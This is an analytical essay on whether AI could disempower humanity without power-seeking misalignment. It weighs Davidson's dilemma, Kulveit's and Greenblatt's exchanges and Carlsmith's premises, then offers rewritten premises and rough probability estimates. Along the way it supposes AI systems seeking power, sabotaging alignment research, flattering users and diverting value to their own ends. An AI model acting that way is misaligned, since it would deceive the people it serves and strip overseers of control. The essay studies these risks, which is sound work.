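Many critics of the 2025 thesis think that delegation to obedient AI systems, if it ended badly at all, would end in something like rule by a dictator who is free to resign but never does. The future might be ruined, but at least one person would still have plenty of influence over it. They argue that people whose AI systems are aligned with them can ask for warnings and advice, and can have the systems represent their interests, so they won't let themselves lose control. If everybody loses control anyway, the systems must have been misaligned, which Carlsmith's premises already cover. If only most people lose it, the rest have gained it, and the danger is a concentration of human power.

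Tom Davidson gives the fullest version of this reply in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, rough notes he wrote after a couple of days with the paper. Davidson, who has also studied how a small group could use AI to stage a coup, thinks all humans could end up powerless even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He didn't calculate that number, so his case rests on the reasons he gives separately for the economy, culture and the state.

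### Davidson's reasons

Davidson agrees that people will stop earning wages but argues that they can still receive income. If AI systems own nothing and get no pay, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them. Some societies might decide to pay AI systems. Davidson expects their wages to stay low, because companies can quickly build more computers and run more copies until each copy earns barely enough to cover its running costs. If AI systems earned more than that, governments could tax the income at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

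Jan Kulveit replied in the comments that taxes and property rights both depend on the state, so people would rely on it more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends on the state completely. Another defender of the thesis answered that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone with no wages to fall back on might starve. This seems right, though it concerns how vulnerable people would be rather than who would have the power. Davidson suggests that a government could give everyone a sum from taxes on AI, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Nobody would then depend on a new decision to pay them each year, though a later government could still repeal the scheme.

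On culture, he accepts that AI will produce most of what people read and watch, but he expects people to decide what sells because they will have the money. He also expects those who get hooked on harmful material to visibly do badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing. Kulveit thinks this argument treats preferences as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He points to anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan that influence right-wing argument in the United States, though their operators have hardly any economic power.

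Copying successful people probably protects us from habits that would ruin us within a few years. It would protect us much less from ideas such as the belief that AI deserves to govern, because holding that belief doesn't harm the individual. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that institutions focused on growth might come to call spending on "legacy" humans speciesist, and someone who agreed could still live very comfortably.

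Davidson also accepts that a state that doesn't need its citizens may stop looking after them, but he doesn't see how the people at the top would lose power too. A few dozen people control the leading AI companies and the governments of the dominant countries. They deal with one another repeatedly, which makes it easier to cooperate, and truthful AI advisers could warn them of what they were about to lose. At worst, he suggests, they could wait in a bunker during intense economic or military competition and then take control of whatever their AI systems had won.

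Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how leaders relate to institutions. The person nominally in charge of a state or large corporation often serves it more than they control it, and he expects institutions to align their AI systems with the institution rather than with that person. A government's AI might serve the state, in which case officials would end up approving whatever it proposed. If it served the president personally, the country would be turning into a dictatorship, and both the state and its citizens would fight that. Davidson asked why officials wouldn't foresee that they would end up approving whatever the AI proposed, and change its goals. He also asked why a system aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

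They disagree partly about what counts as a loss. Davidson expects people to do almost none of the work or decision-making, and he is content with that because he thinks leaving big decisions to humans would be like leaving them to a ten-year-old. He cares whether the decisions are good for people, or are ones people would have wanted. Someone who holds that view could see no disempowerment in a well-run world where no human has given an order for 50 years.

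### Who would receive the power

Kulveit and colleagues had met the same objection when they posted their paper on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. One commenter expected that owners would still be able to prevent serious lying by their AI systems, that AI would not get strong property rights before people trusted its values, and that there would be no world war. A co-author replied that the assumption about AI rights would probably fail first, and added that he had very little sense of what the companies he held shares in were doing. The commenter answered that shareholders don't need to understand a company to receive its profits and spend them on whatever they want.

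A defender of the paper described today's world as full of corruption, coercion and failures to cooperate, all of which AI would make worse. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that these problems mostly move power from some people to others and waste a little of it. He said they don't explain why power would end up with anything non-human while people still own the computers and decide who spends the profits.

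The defender said that bureaucracies and crude automated systems already hold power of this kind, and offered a simple model. Two teams, each made up of people and AI, compete, and the one with more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives the same instruction but requires a guarantee that its people will stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive and that its people would no longer be in charge.

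Greenblatt asked why only one team could survive, and why B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. B's AI can use every strategy that A's AI uses, then let people decide what to do with the winnings. It also has to keep those people alive, but he puts the cost of feeding everybody at about 1 per cent of world output. If the teams start equal and the winner takes everything, B wins almost half the time.

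He then considered what happens if people haven't solved alignment. Suppose B is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. B stops for one month to work on alignment, with an even chance of success. It now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a one-in-three chance, and its alignment work succeeds in half of those cases. B's people win and stay in charge one time in six instead of one in two. That is a large loss, but misaligned AI causes it, as the dilemma predicts.

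Greenblatt has the stronger argument here, because the people in B reserve only the decision about what to do with the winnings, which puts them at little disadvantage in the contest. Taking part in the decisions along the way would put them at a much greater one. If the contest lasted decades instead of a week, B's people might still have the right to give orders at the end but no longer understand enough to give useful ones.

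Another commenter gave a chance of around 40 per cent to something like gradual disempowerment, or extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy, and perhaps 10 per cent to a direct takeover by scheming AI. The 40 per cent figure combines the two outcomes that the dilemma is supposed to separate, so it doesn't help to decide between them.

### Owners who lose control

Greenblatt and Davidson both rely heavily on ownership, but the kings and aristocrats in Duvenaud's comparison, described under premise 5, kept their titles after losing most of their power. Kulveit adds the example of the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, whose predecessors began collecting customs in about the 13th century. Early kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the proceeds. The present king has hardly any say over the taxes or how the proceeds are spent, though officials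 still collect the money in his name.

A commenter under Davidson's notes objected that kings didn't lose their power so gently. Charles I was executed after defying Parliament, James II was deposed, and French revolutionaries executed Louis XVI. Later British kings gave up their remaining power because they had seen that kings could be overthrown or killed. If so, the closest parallel would be AI systems violently taking over some countries and the rest surrendering, which resembles Carlsmith's argument much more than it resembles delegation.

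The same commenter conceded that persuasion also played a part. The best writers were mostly commoners, and some of the aristocrats who read them were persuaded that the people should have more power. AI could win people over in the same way. But the French court put up with Voltaire because none of its supporters were as witty, and AI might make witty writing very cheap to produce. Even if supporters of human control paid for only 1 per cent of the material, their share might be about as engaging as the other 99 per cent.

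In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) gives economic reasons why the aristocracy faded within 100 to 200 years, often without violence. One is that the most valuable kind of capital changed from land to factories, railways and mines. Landowners couldn't protect themselves by buying a share of everything, because most of the growth came from new firms, many of which funded themselves from their own profits instead of outside investment. Landlords also couldn't tell how much a factory would earn on a particular site, so industrialists got the land for less than it was worth to them.

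Growth then diluted the old fortunes. Suppose each economic generation creates far more wealth than existed before. If existing owners capture 99 per cent of the new wealth every time, their share of the total takes 69 generations to halve. Millidge thinks they probably capture less than half in practice. At exactly half, their share would fall below 1 per cent after seven generations, even if they had all become much richer.

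This is a good argument against assuming that today's owners will keep their wealth. Whether people in general lose out depends on who the new owners are. The industrialists who replaced the aristocracy were people, but in Millidge's scenario the newcomers are independent AI systems that build up their own capital. He says that people could avoid this by strictly aligning AI agents with human instructions, and that companies have little direct economic incentive to build independent ones. If all AI systems were obedient, the wealth that today's owners lost would go to other humans. Most of his argument therefore supports the dilemma.

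A more recent example has the same problem. In their exchange with Davidson, defenders of the 2025 thesis pointed out that most people in the United States and Canada could not legally invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. A commenter replied that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people. Davidson concluded that the rules would concentrate wealth among the humans who were allowed to invest.

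Millidge's remaining reason does apply to obedient AI. Investors have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about those companies and have interests of their own. An obedient AI manager would have no such interests, but an investor who can't follow what the company is doing still can't tell whether to ask for something different.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that people will still own AI systems in any real sense. He imagines everybody having a superintelligent system that obeys only them. In that world, the best way to achieve a goal is to give it to the system and set the system free to gather resources and pursue it. People who insist on approving the system's decisions lose to people who don't. The freed systems need not disobey anyone, misunderstand their instructions or conspire with one another. Greenblatt's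 reply to the two-team model partly applies here too, since an owner could free the system to compete but keep the right to spend what it earns. This wouldn't help against owners who gave up that right as well.

### Good advisers on every side

Truthful advice should make it hard to disempower anybody by accident. Duvenaud concedes that AI agents aligned with one person or organisation would at some point naturally start working on the problem of gradual disempowerment themselves, and that it may be part of the alignment problem or an extension of it.

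People may not ask for advice, though. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, proposed on LessWrong that an AI that satisfies unwise people's preferences won't create the wisdom they lack. He called this the "Law of Conservation of Wisdom" and gave the example of American officials who outlawed some Covid-19 testing early in the pandemic. An AI adviser would have told them this was a terrible idea if they had asked. But junior officials in that position ask what the standard procedure is, and senior ones ask which decision is least likely to embarrass them. The AI could answer both questions honestly without mentioning that the pandemic would get worse.

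Not everyone has to listen to good advice, however. In an argument that one LessWrong commenter quoted, Christiano imagines that misaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources and uses all of it to influence the future, while people control the other 99 per cent but use only a tenth of theirs that way. The AI then gets roughly 10 per cent of the influence, but people suffer that loss only once. The commenter applied the same reasoning to people who ignore good advice. If only 1 per cent of people listened, human control over the future might fall a hundredfold without ending. But the 1 per cent who listened would then hold the remaining control, which brings back the problem of concentrated power.

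A more direct answer to the claim about advisers is that rivals have them too. Suppose several small states are in an arms race, each with an AI diplomat perfectly loyal to it. The diplomats might find a settlement that no human negotiator would have thought of, or they might race to be the first to make a threat they can't take back. A state with a weaker diplomat might also reject any complicated deal for fear of a trap. Even when everyone would gain from cooperating, they still have to agree on how to share the gains, and often no split is obviously fair.

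Davidson describes one of the strongest obstacles while making the best case he can for the other side. Before one country's AI can trust a promise from another's, it may have to inspect all the training data and code to make sure nobody has hidden anything. The second country won't allow this unless it already trusts the inspecting AI not to pass on what it learns.

None of this shows that aligned assistants would make the collective problem worse overall. They make it worse when one side's gain is mostly another's loss, as with the two lobbying assistants discussed under premise 3. They should help when a deal would benefit everyone and each side can check that the others are honoring it.

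### Whether good values can compete

In July 2025 Carlsmith gave a talk called "Can goodness compete?", about what might still go wrong after people solve alignment. He distinguishes the labour people use, the values that direct it, and the things those values protect. For example, when parents hire a security guard to watch over their children, the guard does the work and the parents' values direct it. Carlsmith is sure that human labour will eventually be uncompetitive, but this alone wouldn't make human values uncompetitive, because they could still direct AI labour.

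He refers to the 2025 paper when discussing the intuition that something is frightening even if alignment is solved. He thinks this is most cleanly expressed as a second kind of alignment tax. The familiar kind is the burden of getting an AI system to pursue a chosen goal at all, while the second comes from the goal itself. Somebody who refuses to lie or steal, or who has to protect frail human bodies, may be at a disadvantage against a rival without those commitments, even if both have perfectly obedient AI.

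Carlsmith also thinks people too often conflate two ways of losing. The first is an arms race, in which all the parties end up worse off than they could have been, so all of them would welcome an agreement they could rely on. He is optimistic about avoiding many such contests. He worries more about the second, which is that Christiano's *strategy-stealing assumption* might be false. The assumption is that people with good values can copy whatever their competitors do and differ only in how they use what they win, as Greenblatt's team B does.

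The assumption doesn't hold against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", which want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible for its own sake. A locust might burn up a galaxy to reach the next one 1 per cent faster. Anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something couldn't copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for. They couldn't bargain with the locust either, because it is already doing what it likes best.

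The obvious solution is to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful. Carlsmith believes the best futures would require a lot of this, but the control it takes could become oppressive or stop people from learning anything new. One commenter thought he was overstating the danger. The commenter considered it about 80 per cent likely that defenders have the advantage in space, and so thought people could leave the locusts alone and lose only around 20 per cent of the future's value in expectation.

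Carlsmith was talking about the very long term, but a milder version could happen with ordinary investment funds. Suppose that all funds earn 7 per cent a year. Most pay out 3 per cent for people to spend and so grow by 4 per cent, while a few, which start with 1 per cent of the money, have permanent instructions to reinvest everything. After about 160 years, these few funds hold half of all the money. The AI systems managing them are doing exactly what the funds' founders asked. The funds' beneficiaries own more and more wealth that they can never use, so it would be strange to call them powerful.

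The example depends on nobody changing the instructions or taxing the funds for 160 years, which is a lot to assume. But it describes a loss of influence without misaligned AI or a human power grab.

### Where the dilemma holds

The reply's claim about human power is stronger than its claim about misaligned AI. If AI systems obey, whoever has the authority to command them can get a great deal done. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell expects that under full automation, inequality among people will become extreme unless there is a global and highly progressive tax on capital or the rich become unprecedentedly generous. So for most people, delegation is more likely to end with other humans in charge than with nobody in charge.

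Davidson finds the 2025 thesis much more convincing as an account of how markets and cultural change could disempower most people while leaving a few owners and officials in power. This could happen without anyone plotting to seize power, so preventing it would take different measures from preventing a coup, even though the result would be similar.

Human rule might also be temporary. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* warns of a static society with a locked-in ruling caste, and argues that this would make gradual AI catastrophes more likely because the powerful would have less reason to care about humans. In *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz responds to Trammell by asking why we should presume that humans will keep owning the capital. That is a fair question about independent AI systems, but if the systems are obedient, he needs to explain how the owners would lose it.

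The other half of the dilemma is the claim that a loss of control by everyone would have to involve misalignment of the kind Carlsmith's premises cover. This claim is weaker. Davidson's own most convincing scenario for total disempowerment has AI systems that don't seek power but don't serve people properly either. About 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs compete to sell them. Anyone who wants to keep up has to use systems that give them a little of what they want and divert over 99 per cent of the value to ends that people consider worthless. People adopt ideologies that excuse this, and prefer AI that doesn't tell them how much they are losing. These systems are misaligned, but if they don't seek power, premise 4 doesn't cover them. It is hard to believe that they don't, though, because a system that diverts nearly everything it handles to its own ends looks as if it is seeking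 power.

Davidson doubts that such a halfway state could last. People could set millions of AI researchers, each thinking over 100 times as fast as a human, to work on alignment for years. If those systems were reasonably well aligned, each generation would improve the next. If they were badly aligned, they might sabotage the work, which would be the power-seeking Carlsmith describes. Davidson allows that the halfway state could persist if specifying what people would want on reflection proved extremely hard.

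Some of the serious cases could still arise even if alignment were fully solved. Companies might be able to make truthful AI but sell flattering AI because customers prefer it, until even their own staff had no honest system to consult. Davidson found this more persuasive than he had expected. He mainly doubts it because AI has to be truthful where people can check it, and that truthfulness might carry over to what they can't check.

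One of Kulveit's co-authors described a cleaner case in the comments. A leader knowingly accepts a hundred years of wealth and power, after which an AI takes over the leader's domain and does what it wants. Leaders who refuse fall behind those who accept, and somebody who has no power now won't have any later, so even far-sighted leaders feel pressure to agree. Davidson thought the story must involve misalignment, because otherwise the leader could hand over to an AI that represented their interests. The co-author disagreed, saying that people often knowingly give up long-term interests for short-term gains. He also worried that people might deliberately build power-seeking AI and give it power. Such an AI wouldn't count as misaligned in Carlsmith's sense, because its designers would have intended the power-seeking.

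In the hundred-year case, the AI does what the leader agreed to, nobody is deceived, and no human inherits the power, so the case involves neither misaligned AI nor a human power grab. But human influence ends only if practically every powerful person accepts such a deal or loses to those who do. A single government could prevent this by refusing, provided it could still defend itself with obedient systems. Davidson's view that total disempowerment is the less likely outcome is therefore reasonable, although nobody has evidence that it is ten times less likely rather than three or a hundred.

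## Whether the omission is a flaw, and how the premises could be rewritten

Carlsmith's 5 per cent estimate leaves out futures in which everybody loses control through delegation, however likely those futures are. Whether this counts against his argument depends on what he was trying to show.

Delegation doesn't show that the argument is invalid, because it provides no case in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If power-seeking AI permanently disempowered humanity and the result was an existential catastrophe, the conclusion would follow, whatever else people had handed over. Delegation doesn't show that a premise is false either. In the pure delegation case, premises 4 and 5 are false and premise 3 may be, but that case is an imagined future, and the premises are predictions about the real one. Refuting them would require evidence, for example, that alignment is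 easy or that real AI systems won't seek power.

Carlsmith's argument has a limited scope, but that doesn't make it wrong, just as a study of deaths from car crashes isn't wrong because trains also crash. The study would mislead anyone who took its total for all transport deaths. Readers of Carlsmith's argument may similarly be tempted to conclude that humanity is safe if premise 3 is false. That inference is invalid, and he warns against it, noting that the conclusion of a many-step argument can be true even if some of its premises are false.

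### What Carlsmith said he was leaving out

The title of the 2021 report mentions only power-seeking AI. Just before the premises, Carlsmith describes them as one version of the worry, but "not the only version". He soon adds that there are lots of other ways to worry about AI, including about existential catastrophes. He calls his estimate a lower bound and says he would probably add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't quite fit the premises, which would bring it to 6 or 7 per cent. That addition doesn't cover scenarios without misaligned power-seeking, such as delegation.

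Carlsmith made this distinction again in a September 2025 talk at the University of Texas at Austin. He said he was talking about a violent event that anyone watching would recognise as something going horribly wrong, not about gradual disempowerment. A few minutes later, he returned to his comparison with chimpanzees, and an audience member objected that there was never one event when humans rose up against them. Carlsmith agreed and said the analogy had plenty of limits. The objection was good, since what happened to the chimpanzees looks more like a gradual loss than a rebellion. But he was using the comparison only to show that humanity could lose its power without a single AI, or all AI systems together, planning it.

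Carlsmith's essay on what it means to solve the alignment problem gives a reason for keeping the subjects apart. He accepts that it "can still be bad" if people voluntarily give AI systems so much power that the systems end up running civilisation. But he thinks writers on alignment have been too interested in this kind of badness, and have often confused the problem of stopping AI systems from seeking power in unintended ways with that of making sure things go well when systems that don't seek power this way have it anyway. The essay also describes how people might be tempted to understand and decide less and less, and to defer to AI about the rest. He hopes some people will keep trying to understand and shape the situation, with AI systems as their assistants.

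So Carlsmith left delegation out knowingly, and the argument does what he said it would do. His reason for concentrating on power-seeking is easier to criticise. He thought people should be able to correct systems that don't resist, but military rivalry or owners who profit from the systems might prevent this. He also wrote that he would feel "a *lot* less worried" if he learned that one of the premises was false, at least for the next half-century. This is reasonable for power-seeking, which he was discussing, but it would be reasonable for AI in general only if delegation added little to the danger.

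### Footnote 14

Footnote 14 of Carlsmith's report comes close to the 2025 thesis. The report begins with a general picture in which intelligent agents are an extremely powerful force for changing the world, and building agents much more intelligent than people is playing with fire. One objection is that corporations are already more capable than individuals in some ways, and people live with them. In the footnote, Carlsmith answers with the point already mentioned under premise 5, that human abilities and values would not constrain fully "non-human" corporations as they do existing ones.

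An earlier footnote defines human organisations as those in which people are a central part, such as nations, companies and parent-teacher organisations. The grid company clearly meets this definition with 2,000 staff, but may not with 20 who all approve whatever the AI system proposes. It could change in this way without any system seeking power, and it would keep its name, owners and legal duties. Footnote 14 gives a reason to worry about this change, but none of the six premises addresses it.

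Carlsmith admits in the same footnote that his general picture needs more detail. He thinks it could mislead readers about how much individuals matter compared with groups, and how much human intelligence matters compared with technology, culture and trade. He adds that the picture may require fuller automation of human thinking than premise 1 does. The delegation thesis also requires this fuller automation. But he doesn't explain how non-human corporations would arise, or say that they would be dangerous even if every AI system in them were obedient. Kulveit and colleagues supplied both the explanation and the claim.

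### A broader set of premises

Someone who wanted one argument to cover every route could keep Carlsmith's first two premises and change the rest. As in the original, each premise would be conditional on the ones before it:

1. It will become possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to deploy these systems in ways that preserve human influence than in ways that erode it but still look attractive.
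4. Some deployments will erode human influence in high-impact ways, whether because AI systems seek power, because some people use AI against others, or because people hand functions over.
5. This erosion will add up until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost its influence.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The rewritten premises cover nearly every future that the original premises cover, and many that they exclude. Solving alignment would no longer be enough to make the argument fail. Borderline cases would also matter less. The original premise 4 treats the two companion apps differently because of their developers' intentions, but both would count under the new premise if they did enough harm.

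The broader version would also avoid Thorstad's main objection, because the new premises could all be true even if no AI agent would ever pursue power to the point of disempowering humanity.

But the new premise 6 is harder to assess. Carlsmith's 95 per cent applied to losing power to systems that people no longer controlled, and some voluntary handovers might turn out well. Suppose that takeover and delegation are equally likely ways for the new premise 5 to come true, and that 95 per cent of takeovers and 60 per cent of handovers end in catastrophe. Premise 6 then has a probability of 77.5 per cent, which isn't the right figure for either.

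### What the broader version loses

The original argument uses instrumental convergence to explain why things would go wrong, which gives critics a specific claim to attack. Thorstad observes that a system that slightly overvalues situations in which people drink green tea is misaligned but hardly a threat to humanity. Defenders therefore have to show that misalignment will be extreme, for example that systems will care far too little about disempowering people. Thorstad also told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everybody tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is relevant but weak evidence, because a model's answer may be a poor guide to what it would do.

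Evidence against the new premise 4 is much harder to find. A defender could point to delegation if no AI system ever sought power in tests, or to coups if companies stopped replacing workers. Jedlička already criticizes gradual scenarios for including too little about social mechanisms, the recurring processes through which people and institutions affect how a technology spreads. His criticism would be stronger against an argument that doesn't specify any particular route to disempowerment.

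The thresholds would also become vaguer. Carlsmith's own thresholds aren't exact, since he says the premises are too imprecise for a prediction market, but observers could roughly add up a trillion dollars of damage from systems that disobeyed. Nobody has an agreed way of adding up lost influence. The premises would be harder to test, too. Researchers can put an AI system in a contained environment and see whether it tries to get resources it shouldn't have, and Carlsmith expected developers to put a lot of effort into provoking such behaviour. They can't run a similar test to see whether a parliament will still have influence in 2060.

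Engineers would also lose a target for their work, because Carlsmith treats each condition for power-seeking, such as the long-term aims mentioned under premise 4, as a place to intervene. Another condition is that the system judges seeking power to be better than its alternatives. He illustrates this with an employee who thinks she has an even chance of stealing $10 million from her company and getting away with it, though she would have to go on the run afterwards. Better security would lower her chance of success, a job she liked more would give her more to lose, and believing that stealing is wrong would also make her less likely to try. He calls work on what an AI system can do "option control" and work on what it wants "motivation control", and he thinks safety will probably need some of both.

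An obedient grid system has no plan to take over, so neither kind of control would stop the company from depending on it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a path from AI with general capabilities, through the displacement of human labour, to people who can't afford basic needs. It concludes that the risk is hard to manage at the start of this path because people want the capable AI. Most of the work has to come later, in managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met. This work falls more to labour ministries and tax authorities than to AI researchers, and a single argument covering both dangers would make that difference easy to miss.

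### A second argument alongside the first

The alternative is to leave Carlsmith's premises alone and write a separate argument for delegation, again with each step conditional on the earlier ones:

1. AI systems will become able to do most of the work through which people now influence the economy, culture and the state, and will do it more cheaply.
2. People and institutions will hand most of that work over.
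3. People will then lose most of their influence, as well as the work.
4. They will have no realistic way of getting it back.
5. This will be an existential catastrophe.

Steps 2 to 4 resemble a sequence in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* in which authority is transferred, human agency erodes, any means of restoring it is lost, and disempowerment becomes permanent. The paper gives a different sequence for dangers that involve a sudden catastrophe. It rejects a single equation for every danger because a factor that matters a great deal in one may hardly matter in another. Kasirzadeh likewise stated her decisive and accumulative risks as separate hypotheses.

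Capability and adoption are separate steps here because someone could accept step 1 and still expect a strike or a law to prevent step 2. Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. Davidson accepts most of the first two steps but doubts the third, because he expects at least the owners of AI to stay in control. Payroll studies provide evidence about step 2 but almost none about step 4. Planning and strategic awareness are also not part of the argument, so it covers a company that replaces its staff with many narrow programs, which even the broader six premises leave out.

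This seems the better choice. Its main drawback is that one can't just add the two probabilities, because both arguments may apply to the same future. This may happen if people put AI systems in charge of the army and the courts, can no longer take back control, and the systems later stop obeying. If the first argument has a probability of 5 per cent, the second 6, and both apply in 2 per cent of futures, the chance that at least one applies is 9 per cent, not 11.

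### Rough numbers

One way to avoid counting a future twice is to look only at futures in which Carlsmith's chain has already broken. His 2021 probabilities divide the possibilities up to 2070 as follows:

| First premise to fail | Probability | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | APS systems are impossible or too expensive |
| 2 | 13% | There is no strong incentive to build them |
| 3 | 31.2% | Aligned systems are not much harder to build |
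| 4 | 7.3% | Aligned systems are much harder to build, but power-seeking does no great damage |
| 5 | 8.1% | Power-seeking does great damage, but people contain it |
| 6 | 0.3% | Power-seeking AI disempowers humanity without an existential catastrophe |
| None | 5.1% | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe |

The delegation thesis fits most naturally where premise 3 fails. Rob Wiblin introduced it on 80,000 Hours as a claim about what could happen even if people solve alignment. If *q* is the probability that delegation leads to an existential catastrophe by 2070 in such a future, delegation adds 0.312 × *q* to the total. That is 1.6 percentage points if *q* is 5 per cent and 3.1 if *q* is 10 per cent. If *q* is about 16.5 per cent, delegation adds 5.1 points, as much as the whole original argument.

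These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has a good estimate of *q*. In a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's post on the 2025 paper, one of its authors wrote that even fully aligned personal AI representatives won't necessarily solve important collective action problems in people's favour. That is a reason to put *q* above zero, but not a guide to how far above. Davidson's dilemma is a reason to keep it low, at least if rule by a few people doesn't count. One could also calculate *q* from the steps of the second argument. Someone who gave a 60 per cent chance that people hand over most of the work, 40 per cent that they then lose influence, 30 per cent that the loss is permanent and 70 per cent that it is a catastrophe would get about 5 per cent. Carlsmith warns that splitting a prediction into many steps can make the answer artificially low, and this applies here as much as to his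 own six premises.

Premise 1 now looks much more likely than it did in 2021, but this doesn't affect the comparison, because both totals include the probabilities of premises 1 and 2 as factors. If both premises were certain, the original argument would give 9.9 per cent and delegation would add 0.6 × *q*, and the two would still be equal when *q* is about 16.5 per cent.

The probability of premise 3 matters much more. If it were 20 per cent instead of 40, with the later premises unchanged, the danger from delegation would equal the danger in the original argument at a *q* of about 6 per cent. If it were 60 per cent, *q* would have to be 37 per cent. For someone optimistic about alignment, then, even a modest *q* makes delegation the larger danger. The wording of the premises also matters. An appendix to Carlsmith's report compresses the argument into three premises, with probabilities of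 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and drops the separate premise about incentives. In that version, the two dangers are equal at a *q* of about 11 per cent.

The calculation leaves out delegation in the table's other futures. Where premise 2 fails, Carlsmith expects AI systems that aren't APS systems to be "basically the only game in town", and people could still hand most of their work to them. Where premise 4 fails, systems might be misaligned but too short-sighted to seek much power, and companies might use them widely. Where premise 5 fails, people have just contained a very damaging outbreak of power-seeking, and they might then trust AI less or use more of it to monitor the rest. If the same *q* applied in these three cases as well as where premise 3 fails, a *q* of 5 per cent would add 3 percentage points instead of 1.6, and a *q* of 8.6 per cent would make the risk from delegation equal to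 that from the original argument. There is no particular reason to expect the same *q* in every case, and public fear might well lower it where premise 5 fails.
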